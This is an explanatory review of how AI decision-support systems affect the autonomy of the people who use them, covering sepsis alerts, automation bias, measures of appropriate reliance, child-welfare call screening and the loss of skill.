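# Human autonomy in the design of AI decision-support systems: dependence, control and loss of skill

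## What does autonomy mean when a decision-support system is designed?

A decision-support system is a computer system that gives a person a score, alert, ranking, recommendation or draft to use in making a decision. Doctors consult such systems when they diagnose, judges when they rule on parole, and many other people when they want advice on almost anything. In each case a person is supposed to make the decision. The question for human autonomy is whether that person really does make it, and whether they still could if the system were wrong or missing. Designers have been asking this since the 1990s, and governments now take an interest too. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI.

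Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model meant to detect sepsis early. The current version, described in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), uses 66 features of each patient's record to compute a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability. Each health system picks a threshold, and when a score crosses it, an alert appears as a prompt to consider treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's own count of 731 hospitals using this version in August 2025.

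*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, retells an example from the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen. He imagined a computer system that asks people applying for unemployment benefits a long series of personal questions and then checks the answers for inconsistencies, as a sign of fraud. Suppose a caseworker receives the result as a risk score. If the score is high, the caseworker may hold back the payment and investigate; if it is low, the money goes out.

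People also use chatbots to help them make decisions. Someone asks which laptop to buy, or whether to take a job, and gets a recommendation in fluent prose. Usually no institution has set a threshold or trained the user, and nobody else looks at the answer. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week.

### Value sensitive design

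Value sensitive design is a method that treats human values as requirements to study and build for throughout the design process. Friedman and colleagues define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, and they distinguish values from usability. Nielsen's fraud checker could be quick, consistent and easy to learn, and people might still reject it because it intrudes on their privacy. A design can also serve both, and *Value Sensitive Design*, an earlier draft by Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003), gives the example of an adaptable interface that is easy to use and promotes the user's autonomy.

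The method combines three kinds of investigation, and designers go back and forth between them. In the conceptual investigation, they work out whom the system affects, which values are at stake and what exactly each value means. In the empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, observation, surveys or experiments, and compare what people do with what they say they do. In the technical investigation, they examine which features of a design help or hinder a value, and what new features would support it better.

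A project on web cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows how analysis, design and evaluation can inform one another. The researchers first worked out what informed consent would require online. They then checked Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against those criteria and found that in 1999, as in 1995, both accepted every cookie by default. So they redesigned the Mozilla browser to show each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived. Evaluations during the project added another criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent start to answer by rote, even when a request is important. Frequent alarms from hospital monitors can numb staff in the same way.

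The method also requires designers to list two groups of people. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected without interacting with either. The nurse who reads a sepsis alert is a direct stakeholder, and the patient is an indirect one. Which group someone belongs to can depend on the design. An applicant who answers the fraud checker's questions is a direct stakeholder, but if the agency computed the score from files it already held, the same applicant would be an indirect stakeholder and would be less likely to notice that a score exists. Much of the writing on AI and autonomy concerns people in the applicant's position. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) focuses instead on the person who is supposed to decide. The discussion below is mainly about that person's autonomy, whether they are a clinician, a caseworker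 or a chatbot user.

### The definition and its parts

Friedman and colleagues define autonomy as people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them achieve their goals. More than twenty years later, *Design for Human Autonomy* (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) cites nearly the same wording as the standard definition in value sensitive design.

In the sepsis case, deciding means judging from the chart, observations at the bedside and the alert whether the patient may be septic. Planning means arranging what comes next, such as a blood test now, another look in an hour and a word with the doctor on the night shift. An alert that arrives too late leaves time to react but very little time to plan. Acting requires means and authority, so a person may be able to decide and plan but not to act. Buijsman and colleagues describe NarxCare, an American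 system that scores patients for possible opioid addiction. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licence. Such a doctor can disagree with the system and still not dare to act on that judgement.

The words "they believe" make the person the judge of what helps, so a designer cannot claim to have served a clinician's autonomy merely by steering the clinician to the right answer. But a nurse who trusts a false alert and acts on it believes that the action will help. On a strict reading, the nurse has lost no autonomy, although the patient gets a treatment that nobody who knew the facts would have chosen. A fuller account has to cover how well founded the belief is.

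Finally, the goals have to be the person's own. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *User Autonomy*, describe autonomy as acting on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. Friedman (1998), in *User Autonomy*, a report on a workshop of designers, allows that people may discover their goals while using a technology and that their surroundings may shape them. If someone asks a chatbot about laptops and ends up wanting a tablet, that change alone does not mean they have lost autonomy.

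How free a person should be to decide also depends on the setting. Van de Poel and colleagues separate three meanings of autonomy: agency, or control over one's actions; freedom from interference; and responsibility, meaning the ability to give reasons for a choice. A caseworker has limited freedom because the law fixes who qualifies for benefits, but has a strong duty to give reasons. A high score from the system is a poor reason to give a family whose payment has stopped.

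### Four ways a design helps or hinders

In *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) proposed that engineers judge software agents by their effect on user autonomy as well as by usual measures such as correctness, efficiency and reliability. They identified four aspects of a system that matter for autonomy: its capability, its complexity, what users know about it, and whether anyone has misrepresented it.

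Capability means that the system provides the functions people need for their goals. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe a colleague, Jim, whose new video-conferencing equipment had no off switch for the camera or the microphone, so he fixed an index card over the lens and sewed a small felt bag for the microphone. The sepsis alert gives clinicians a function they lacked. Wong and colleagues found that, when the model correctly flagged septic patients, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. But Epic advises disregarding scores from the first hour when no blood count is available, and at the University of Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour, before any usable score existed. The hospital controls the off switch. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* records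 that the university paused the alerts of an earlier version in April 2020, after nurses reported too many of them.

Complexity undermines autonomy when a function exists but people cannot in practice use it. Friedman attributes this to systems that demand more skill, memory or attention than their users have. Each sepsis alert is easy to read, but the number of alerts strains staff. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues counted about 24 false alerts for every true one at three Boston-area hospitals, which used a version of the alert that Epic had not tuned to local patients.

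Hospitals often respond by muting the alert for some hours after it fires. This spares nurses some interruptions but loses much of the alert's benefit. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. AUC measures how well a score separates patients who will develop a condition from those who will not, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The score probably fell because an early false alarm silences a later, correct one.

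People often need to know how a system works to use it as they wish. Friedman's example is a mail filter that deletes messages by rules the user never sees. Epic's sepsis model is proprietary, and Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported researchers' concern about the opacity of its first version. Even when users can see a score, they need local knowledge to interpret it. According to Wong and colleagues, the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With those thresholds, a score of 30 would set off an alarm at Michigan but not at Emory, and a nurse who moved between them would have to relearn what the score meant.

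Misrepresentation is false or inaccurate information about the system, which leads people to expect things it cannot do. The first version of the sepsis model is a fair example. Its fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a study by Michigan researchers, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and the researchers by clinical criteria, but a clinician who read the fact sheet would still have been misled.

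For the second version, Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86 agree well with the 0.82 to 0.92 that Wong and colleagues measured. But even an accurate figure can create a wrong expectation. Tuttle and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score, but only 0.62 when they counted every score as it came up, which is how a nurse on the ward sees them.

### Competence and authenticity

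While the four aspects describe the system, Buijsman and colleagues start from the person and divide autonomy into competence, the ability to judge and act well in a domain, and authenticity, acting on goals and values that are one's own. Both can suffer in one domain and stay intact in others. A doctor who can no longer read a scan without help may still run a household, vote and choose friends as before. Some of these losses are harmless. A programmer who forgets how to write certain code by hand, but builds better software with an assistant, has lost a little autonomy in one task and gained more in pursuing the larger goal.

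They also separate what happens during use from what builds up over time. During use, the main threat to competence is that wrong outputs look like right ones. A crack in a shovel is visible. A radiologist running an MRI scan can see that a patient has failed to hold their breath, and knows the image will be poor. Most AI systems give no such signs, so users cannot tell when to rely on the output and when to stop and think. This fills the gap in the older definition. The nurse who acts on a false alert believes it will help but cannot check that belief, and competence includes knowing when to doubt. Over time, the threat is that people lose skills through lack of use or never acquire them.

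Authenticity can fail within a single decision. A hiring manager committed to fairness may unknowingly act against that commitment by using a biased filter to cut 250 applications to five or six. A slower danger is that a person's values change. Philosophers disagree about when such a change counts as the person's own, but Buijsman and colleagues require at least that the person be able to become aware of it.

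Buijsman and colleagues draw on an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that the researchers had biased for or against it. Both the posts and the opinions the writers reported afterwards leaned toward the model's view. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% noticed it when it went against their view. This is good evidence that a model can influence people in one sitting without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues also hypothesise that such shifts accumulate over months of use into values a person would disown. This hypothesis matters most for the chatbot, because its users ask it what to want as well as how to get it.

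### Degree of automation

How much of the work a system does is separate from how it affects the person. To describe the division of work, researchers still use a model from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out), which roughly follow the steps by which a person handles information, from sensing to responding. In this model, a designer can automate each stage to a low or a high level, independently of the others. The three systems break down into these stages as follows.

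| Stage | Sepsis alert | Caseworker's risk score | Chatbot recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The model draws on the patient's record every 15 minutes | The system puts questions to the applicant | The user describes the situation; the chatbot may search for more |
| Analysing it | The model computes a score | The system checks for inconsistencies and computes a score | The chatbot compares the options |
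| Selecting an action | The alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment; the clinician chooses | The caseworker chooses whether to pay or investigate | The chatbot proposes an option; the user accepts it or not |
| Carrying it out | The clinician | The caseworker | The user |

The degree of automation is how far a system goes along these stages and how much it does at each. In a summary by MITRE, an American research organisation, decision support is the mode in which the system suggests and the human decides and acts. At higher levels the system decides and the human can only agree or veto, and at the highest level the human can do nothing. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a similar scale based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They use "autonomy" to mean roughly what "degree of automation" means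 here. They argue that developers can choose the level regardless of what the agent is capable of, so a very capable system may still leave most decisions to its user.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human operators of complex systems, agree with other critics that these stage-and-level models may be poor descriptions of what such operators do. A low degree of automation also does not guarantee autonomy. Friedman's mail filter does little more than gather information, but it can leave out a message and so settle a decision before the user knows there is one to make.

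### What people stand to lose

The most immediate threat to autonomy is loss of control over the decision. For example, a clinician signs the order, but the system's score in effect determines the decision because of institutional pressure, lack of time or automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's advice instead of checking for oneself. Loss of skill is slower and harder to see, because results may stay as good or improve while the system works. People may lose existing skills through lack of use, which is called deskilling, or beginners may fail to acquire a skill because the system does the work they would have learned from.

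The remaining threat appears only when the system fails. It may go down, which everyone notices, or give a wrong output with no sign of error. Either way, someone has to carry on by other means. Friedman's workshop report describes software for teaching US Navy students to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps would work, and students who explored them came to understand the plant well, but the Navy wanted them to learn one procedure: "There will be no free-form light-offs." It had sound reasons, since a fixed routine is easier to complete under stress, and Friedman accepts that safety can justify limits on autonomy. But valves stick and parts break, and a technician who knows only the routine has little basis for deciding what to do when a step doesn't work.

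## Who makes the decision when a person works from a system's advice?

Most organisations that use decision-support systems require a person to review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. This works only if people review the output effectively and consistently, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that they do not always do so. A nurse or a caseworker can keep full formal authority while the system's advice in effect determines the outcome. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the advice shapes the person's judgement, nothing shows which outputs are unreliable, checking takes time, and the institution may penalise anyone who disagrees.

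### How control passes to the system

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. To test this, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had some participants diagnose a skin condition from a photograph before seeing an AI's suggestion, and showed others the suggestion first. Among primary care physicians who also read a language model's written explanation, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. This classification is rough because each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions. Average accuracy was about the same in both orders.

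A wrong suggestion can lead people to make mistakes in work they could do correctly without help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists could rate most mammograms correctly without help, but when the suggestion was wrong, the share that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the very experienced it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A clinic would probably not keep a product that was wrong so often, so these figures do not predict how many errors real systems cause.

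This is automation bias, which predates modern AI and which researchers first described in aviation. In medicine, *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read heart traces in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The radiologists made errors of commission. A nurse who overlooks a septic patient because no alert has fired makes an error of omission.

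People could correct for all this if they had a sign of when to distrust the advice, but most AI systems give no such sign. According to Buijsman and colleagues, a skilled user of any tool attends to the task and hardly notices the tool while it works. When the tool breaks, the user's attention shifts to it, and the user starts to reason about what has gone wrong. Part of skill is making this shift at the right moment, which requires a sign. Pilots, for example, memorize what to do when each warning light comes on. In the Boeing 737 Max accidents, the pilots did not know what was failing or how to correct it, and people now regard that as a serious design error.

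AI errors follow patterns. Systems become less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, and an image classifier that relies too much on colour may mistake other bright yellow objects for bananas. But someone looking at a single output can rarely tell whether the input was unusual or which pattern the system used. Confidence scores are not a reliable guide, because slight changes to an image can make a system give an absurd answer with high confidence. The user is left with an overall figure, such as 90% accuracy, which doesn't help identify the one case in ten that is wrong. Without a sign of trouble, the user feels no doubt and carries on. Buijsman and colleagues conclude that this damages metacognition, people's ability to monitor their own thinking.

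The argument is strongest where people never learn how their decisions turned out. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), more than 400 online workers played an oil-drilling game, most with a system that suggested where to drill. Players followed the suggestions about as much as the system's accuracy warranted, and showed neither automation bias nor an aversion to advice. But they saw each well's yield as soon as they drilled it, so they lost points at once if they followed a bad suggestion. A caseworker who withholds a benefit payment may wait months to learn whether the applicant was honest, or never find out.

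Even someone who suspects an error needs time to find it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to a system more often the harder its output is to verify. If it takes five minutes to check a sepsis alert against the chart and the patient, checking the 21 to 35 alerts raised for each true case takes roughly two to three hours. Staff who don't have that time will either treat on the alert or ignore it, without judging whether it was right.

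Penalties, by contrast, can control even people whose judgement is sound. Suppose a doctor is convinced that a high score from NarxCare, the opioid-risk system, is wrong. Following the score leaves the patient's pain untreated, while prescribing puts the doctor's licence at risk. A doctor who follows a score they distrust is not biased towards it, although *ChatGPT in Medical Education* treats prescription drug monitoring as a case of automation bias. Better training would not help such a doctor, but a safe way to record disagreement might.

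People sometimes take back control secretly. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) recounts a case study of loan officers whose main job had become entering data into an AI system and telling applicants its decisions. The officers started manipulating the data to get the answers they wanted. They regained some influence over the loans, but the records would have shown them agreeing with the system every time.

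### Two rates for appropriate reliance

How often people agree with a system reveals little about whether they rely on it sensibly, since agreement is right when the advice is right. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that separate the cases. Both require the person to answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions, which in words are:

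- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct, the share in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

A hypothetical radiologist judges 100 scans as cancer or no cancer. In 20 of them, she is wrong at first and the system is right. She switches to the system's answer in 15 of these, so her RAIR is 15/20 = 0.75. In another 10, she is right at first and the system is wrong. She keeps her answer in 3 of these, so her RSR is 3/10 = 0.30. In the other 70, she and the system agree, correctly in 65 and wrongly in 5. The table compares her with people who treat the same advice differently.

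| How the person treats the advice | RAIR | RSR | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 0 | 1 | 75 |
| The invented radiologist | 0.75 | 0.30 | 83 |
| Always follows it | 1 | 0 | 85 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 1 | 1 | 95 |

The system has helped the radiologist, who gets 83 right instead of the 75 she would have got alone, but she would have done slightly better by always following its advice. Someone who followed the advice in 75% of disagreements, with no idea whether it was right, would have an RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.25. The two rates add up to 1 whatever share such a person follows, so any excess over 1 is a simple measure of how well someone tells good advice from bad. The radiologist's rates add up to 1.05, so her judgement contributes very little.

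An intervention can improve either RAIR or RSR and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples alongside the advice had a higher RAIR than people who saw only the features behind it, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right. Not every explanation has this effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be chance. Still, the experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

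*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found no sign that higher stakes made people better judges of an AI's advice. In the study, 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. Some read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a bonus of £1.50. The others read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose a bonus of £4.50. The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis. Their median rate of switching to correct advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) was 0.67, and their median rate of keeping a correct first answer against wrong advice (RSR) was 0.33, compared with 0.61 and 0.42 in the other group. The two medians add up to 1.00 in the high-stakes group and 1.03 in the other. A sum of 1 means switching equally often to right and wrong advice, so the typical participant in either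 group could barely tell good advice from bad. The difference in RSR between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated the diagnosis as equally important, so the threat may not have felt very real.

The rates have limits outside the laboratory. Few hospitals record what a clinician thought before an alert appeared, and nobody can compute either rate without that first judgement. Both rates also assume a correct answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may not have one. If someone asks a chatbot whether to take a job, there may be no fact to score the reply against. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object that measures of reliance often miss when a system is useful to clinicians. A sepsis score that prompts a doctor to order a different test may be valuable even if the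 doctor never accepts or rejects the score. The two rates are still the clearest measure available for the narrower question of whether people catch errors.

### Doctors and lay people with wrong advice

Understanding AI's weaknesses may not protect people from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

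Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The physicians with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9% and those with flawed suggestions 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

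The averages cover all six cases, although the advice contained errors in only three. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, it chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones and made about four times as many mistakes on them as the first group. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It does show that training and a free choice to consult the system were not enough to protect them from its errors.

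The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, compares people with and without medical knowledge. Its 623 lay participants each judged whether the mole in each of 12 photographs was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%.

The lay participants gained because they deferred to the AI, but they also deferred to it when it was wrong. When a language model explained the AI's answer in prose, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points on photographs the AI got right and fell by 21.1 points on those it got wrong. When they saw only the answer and a confidence level, the rise was 8.6 points and the fall was 14.6. The language model's explanations often made a wrong answer plausible by citing standard signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry,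 that were only partly present in the photograph.

These figures imply that a lay user who reads the prose explanation gains on average 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*) points, where *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right. With ten right out of 12, that is about 7.7 points, which matches the gain that Xu and colleagues measured. The gain falls to zero when *p* is roughly 0.61. Below that accuracy, people would do better on their own if they followed the system as readily as they followed this one. They might well do so, because a less accurate system can write equally fluent explanations.

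The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task: naming the condition in a photograph without a list of options. Working alone, they gave a correct first answer in 11.5% of cases, and with the AI's help this rose by about 21 percentage points. Wrong suggestions barely changed their accuracy. In Zewe's MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

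This is plausible, and it fits the finding that medical students deferred more than physicians on the same task. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so even accepting every wrong suggestion could not have lowered their accuracy much. Dratsch's radiologists were right about 80% of the time without wrong suggestions and much less often with them. Together, the studies suggest that expertise gives some protection against wrong advice, but much less than the dermatology result alone would imply. People who use a chatbot to look into their own symptoms usually have no such expertise, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes patients who arrive at the clinic already convinced of a wrong diagnosis.

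### Call screeners who overrode a faulty score

The best evidence that people can keep control comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether hotline reports of possible abuse or neglect should be investigated. Since August 2016, a system has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from administrative records. If the part of the score that predicts removal from the home reaches 18 for any child, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

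For some time after the launch, a technical fault fed the model zeros where there should have been a history, so some families got a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The workers took the system into account. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the families that it would have put in the highest risk group, and afterwards 71%. But they also used their own judgment. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of those in the first group led to services for the family, compared with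 15% in the second.

Workers were less successful when the fault made a score too high. They investigated 66% of all the families that the system labelled as requiring an investigation, and 57% of those it had labelled by mistake. So they overrode wrong labels more often than labels in general, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. Some of the wrongly labelled families that they investigated may have warranted a visit for other reasons. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected scores that were too high.

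Several features of the job probably helped. The workers had listened to the call, which the model had not used, and they could look up the family's correct history in the records. They had also learned to screen calls before the score was introduced. Even without knowing that anything was broken, they could form a view from information the fault had not affected. The radiologists and the lay participants in the dermatology study had only the image and the suggestion. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the launch would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data.

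They also suggest that the type of task matters. Automation bias appears mostly in diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, while its opposite, algorithm aversion, appears mostly in forecasts of what people will do. Someone who has seen an algorithm make a mistake may stop using it even when it is more accurate than they are. A caseworker who ignores every fraud score after one bad experience keeps control of the decisions but may make worse ones.

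### Taking options away

Some systems go beyond advice and remove the options they rate as bad. Faas and colleagues studied this with 274 people who watched ten short videos of a delivery drone. Each video ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or a tree ahead, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one of six actions. Depending on the group, the AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In each of the first nine videos, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out.

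People who had only one action left performed best and decided fastest. The experiment's design guaranteed this, since the remaining action was always correct until the last video, in which every action led to a crash. But they also felt less autonomous than every other group, and they rated the work as less meaningful than people with two or six options did. Their perceived autonomy, on a seven-point scale, was 0.2 to 0.5 points lower than the other groups' after the first video and 0.6 to 0.9 points lower after the ninth. The task took only about ten minutes, so a job of this kind might have a larger effect, though the experiment cannot show that.

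Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous chose correctly more often, by about five percentage points for each point on the scale. Faas and colleagues suggest that a sense of autonomy may improve performance. Performing well could equally increase the sense of autonomy, because participants learned after each video whether they had saved the drone, and someone who keeps saving it has good reason to feel in control.

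People who chose from two options felt about as autonomous as people who chose from six, although the AI had already ruled out the other four. Faas and colleagues warn that an employer could satisfy workers with choices that make no practical difference. In value sensitive design, autonomy is an ability, and people can feel that they have it when they do not. Ji (2026) makes a related argument in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*: when someone is making a choice such as a career, a system that ranks the options can weaken the person's ability to question the ranking, even though the choice still looks free. Survey responses from staff who say they feel in charge are therefore weak evidence that they are.

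### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that on average people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. If people and the system caught each other's errors, the two together should outperform either alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person tended to lower the result when the AI was better. The invented radiologist fits this pattern, with 83 correct when using the system, compared with 75 when working alone and 85 for the system by itself.

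The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, but better systems do not by themselves solve the problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although the model scored higher when it worked alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and other work in which physicians gained more when they had training or when the model was part of a collaborative workflow. Johnson (2026) still considers the benefits of human-AI combinations not fully realised.

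How much a person adds to a decision depends less on the system's average accuracy than on whether the person has independent information and uses it. Some people conclude from results like these that machines should take over such tasks completely. They reason that if a system is right more often than its user and the user cannot tell when it is wrong, the most accurate policy is to follow it every time, which leaves little reason to employ the user. The Allegheny County case is the best reply. A faulty system kept producing scores that looked normal, and families got help because call workers knew things the scores did not reflect.

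### When approval is a decision

A simple test is to imagine that the system had given the opposite advice in the same case. If the person would have approved that just as readily, the approval was a formality. The call workers partly pass this test, because they investigated many families despite a score that was too low. Most of the lay participants who accepted a wrong verdict on a mole would probably fail it. The doctor who distrusts a NarxCare score but obeys it would notice the error and still fail, because acting on it would be too risky. A participant with only one available action had to approve it or let the drone crash.

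The test of people's judgement is whether they reject wrong outputs more often than right ones. How often they disagree with the system overall is a poor substitute. Someone who rejects a quarter of the outputs at random looks independent but exercises no judgement, while someone who accepts nearly everything from a very accurate system may have checked each case. In Allegheny County, people did reject wrong outputs more often than right ones, though not by much when the scores were too high.

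A person can also decide in advance to accept a system's advice. A radiologist who has compared a system's ratings with biopsy results for a year may choose to accept its ratings for one type of scan without checking them. Each later approval is a formality, but the choice to rely on the system was a real decision. It remains the radiologist's own as long as they keep track of the results and can reverse it.

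When a caseworker has forty files to clear by the end of the day and pays or withholds benefits according to the system's score, the manager who set the workload and the official who set the threshold have in effect decided those cases instead of the caseworker, without seeing the files.

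## Do experienced professionals lose the skills they hand over to AI?

A radiologist who chooses to accept an AI system's ratings for one type of scan may, after a few years without practice, no longer read those scans well enough to reverse that choice. People do lose skills when they stop doing a task altogether, but researchers know much less about what happens to experienced people who keep doing a task with AI's help. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, where one study found a marked drop in unaided performance and two others found none.

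### How a practised skill fades

The simplest cause of skill loss is lack of practice, which harms some skills much faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had lost much more of their ability to recall procedures, keep track of completed steps, picture where the aircraft was and do sums in their heads. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly alone under visual rules, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

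People may also pay less attention while a system is helping them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was marking suspicious growths, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both effects occurred while doctors had or expected help, but if looking less carefully becomes a habit, it could continue when the AI is off.

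People also keep their judgement accurate through feedback, by deciding for themselves and then finding out whether they were right. A doctor who sees the system's answer first often has no separate judgement to check, so they learn little, even from a correct result, about how they would have done alone. Their confidence may then fall. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), an experienced accountant describes "feeling uncertain regarding how one should carry out the task" after her firm withdrew the software that used to do it. Someone this uncertain has good reason to use a system whenever one is available, and so gets even less practice.

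### Lost skill or less effort?

Poor unaided performance does not prove that someone has lost a skill. A doctor who has got used to a second pair of eyes may simply look less carefully when it is missing. For the patient with a missed growth the cause makes no difference, but the remedy does. A lost skill takes practice to rebuild, while a fixed minimum inspection time might be enough to correct a lapse in effort. The two explanations predict different results:

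| What researchers could measure | If the skill has declined | If only effort has dropped |
|---|---|---|
| First cases after the AI is gone for good | Performance stays low | Performance recovers once people know that no help is coming |
| Effect of extra time or a reminder to take care | Small | Large |
| Eye movements and inspection time | Possibly normal, though the person misses things in plain view | Narrower or shorter than before |
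| Recovery | Takes practice | Takes little or none |

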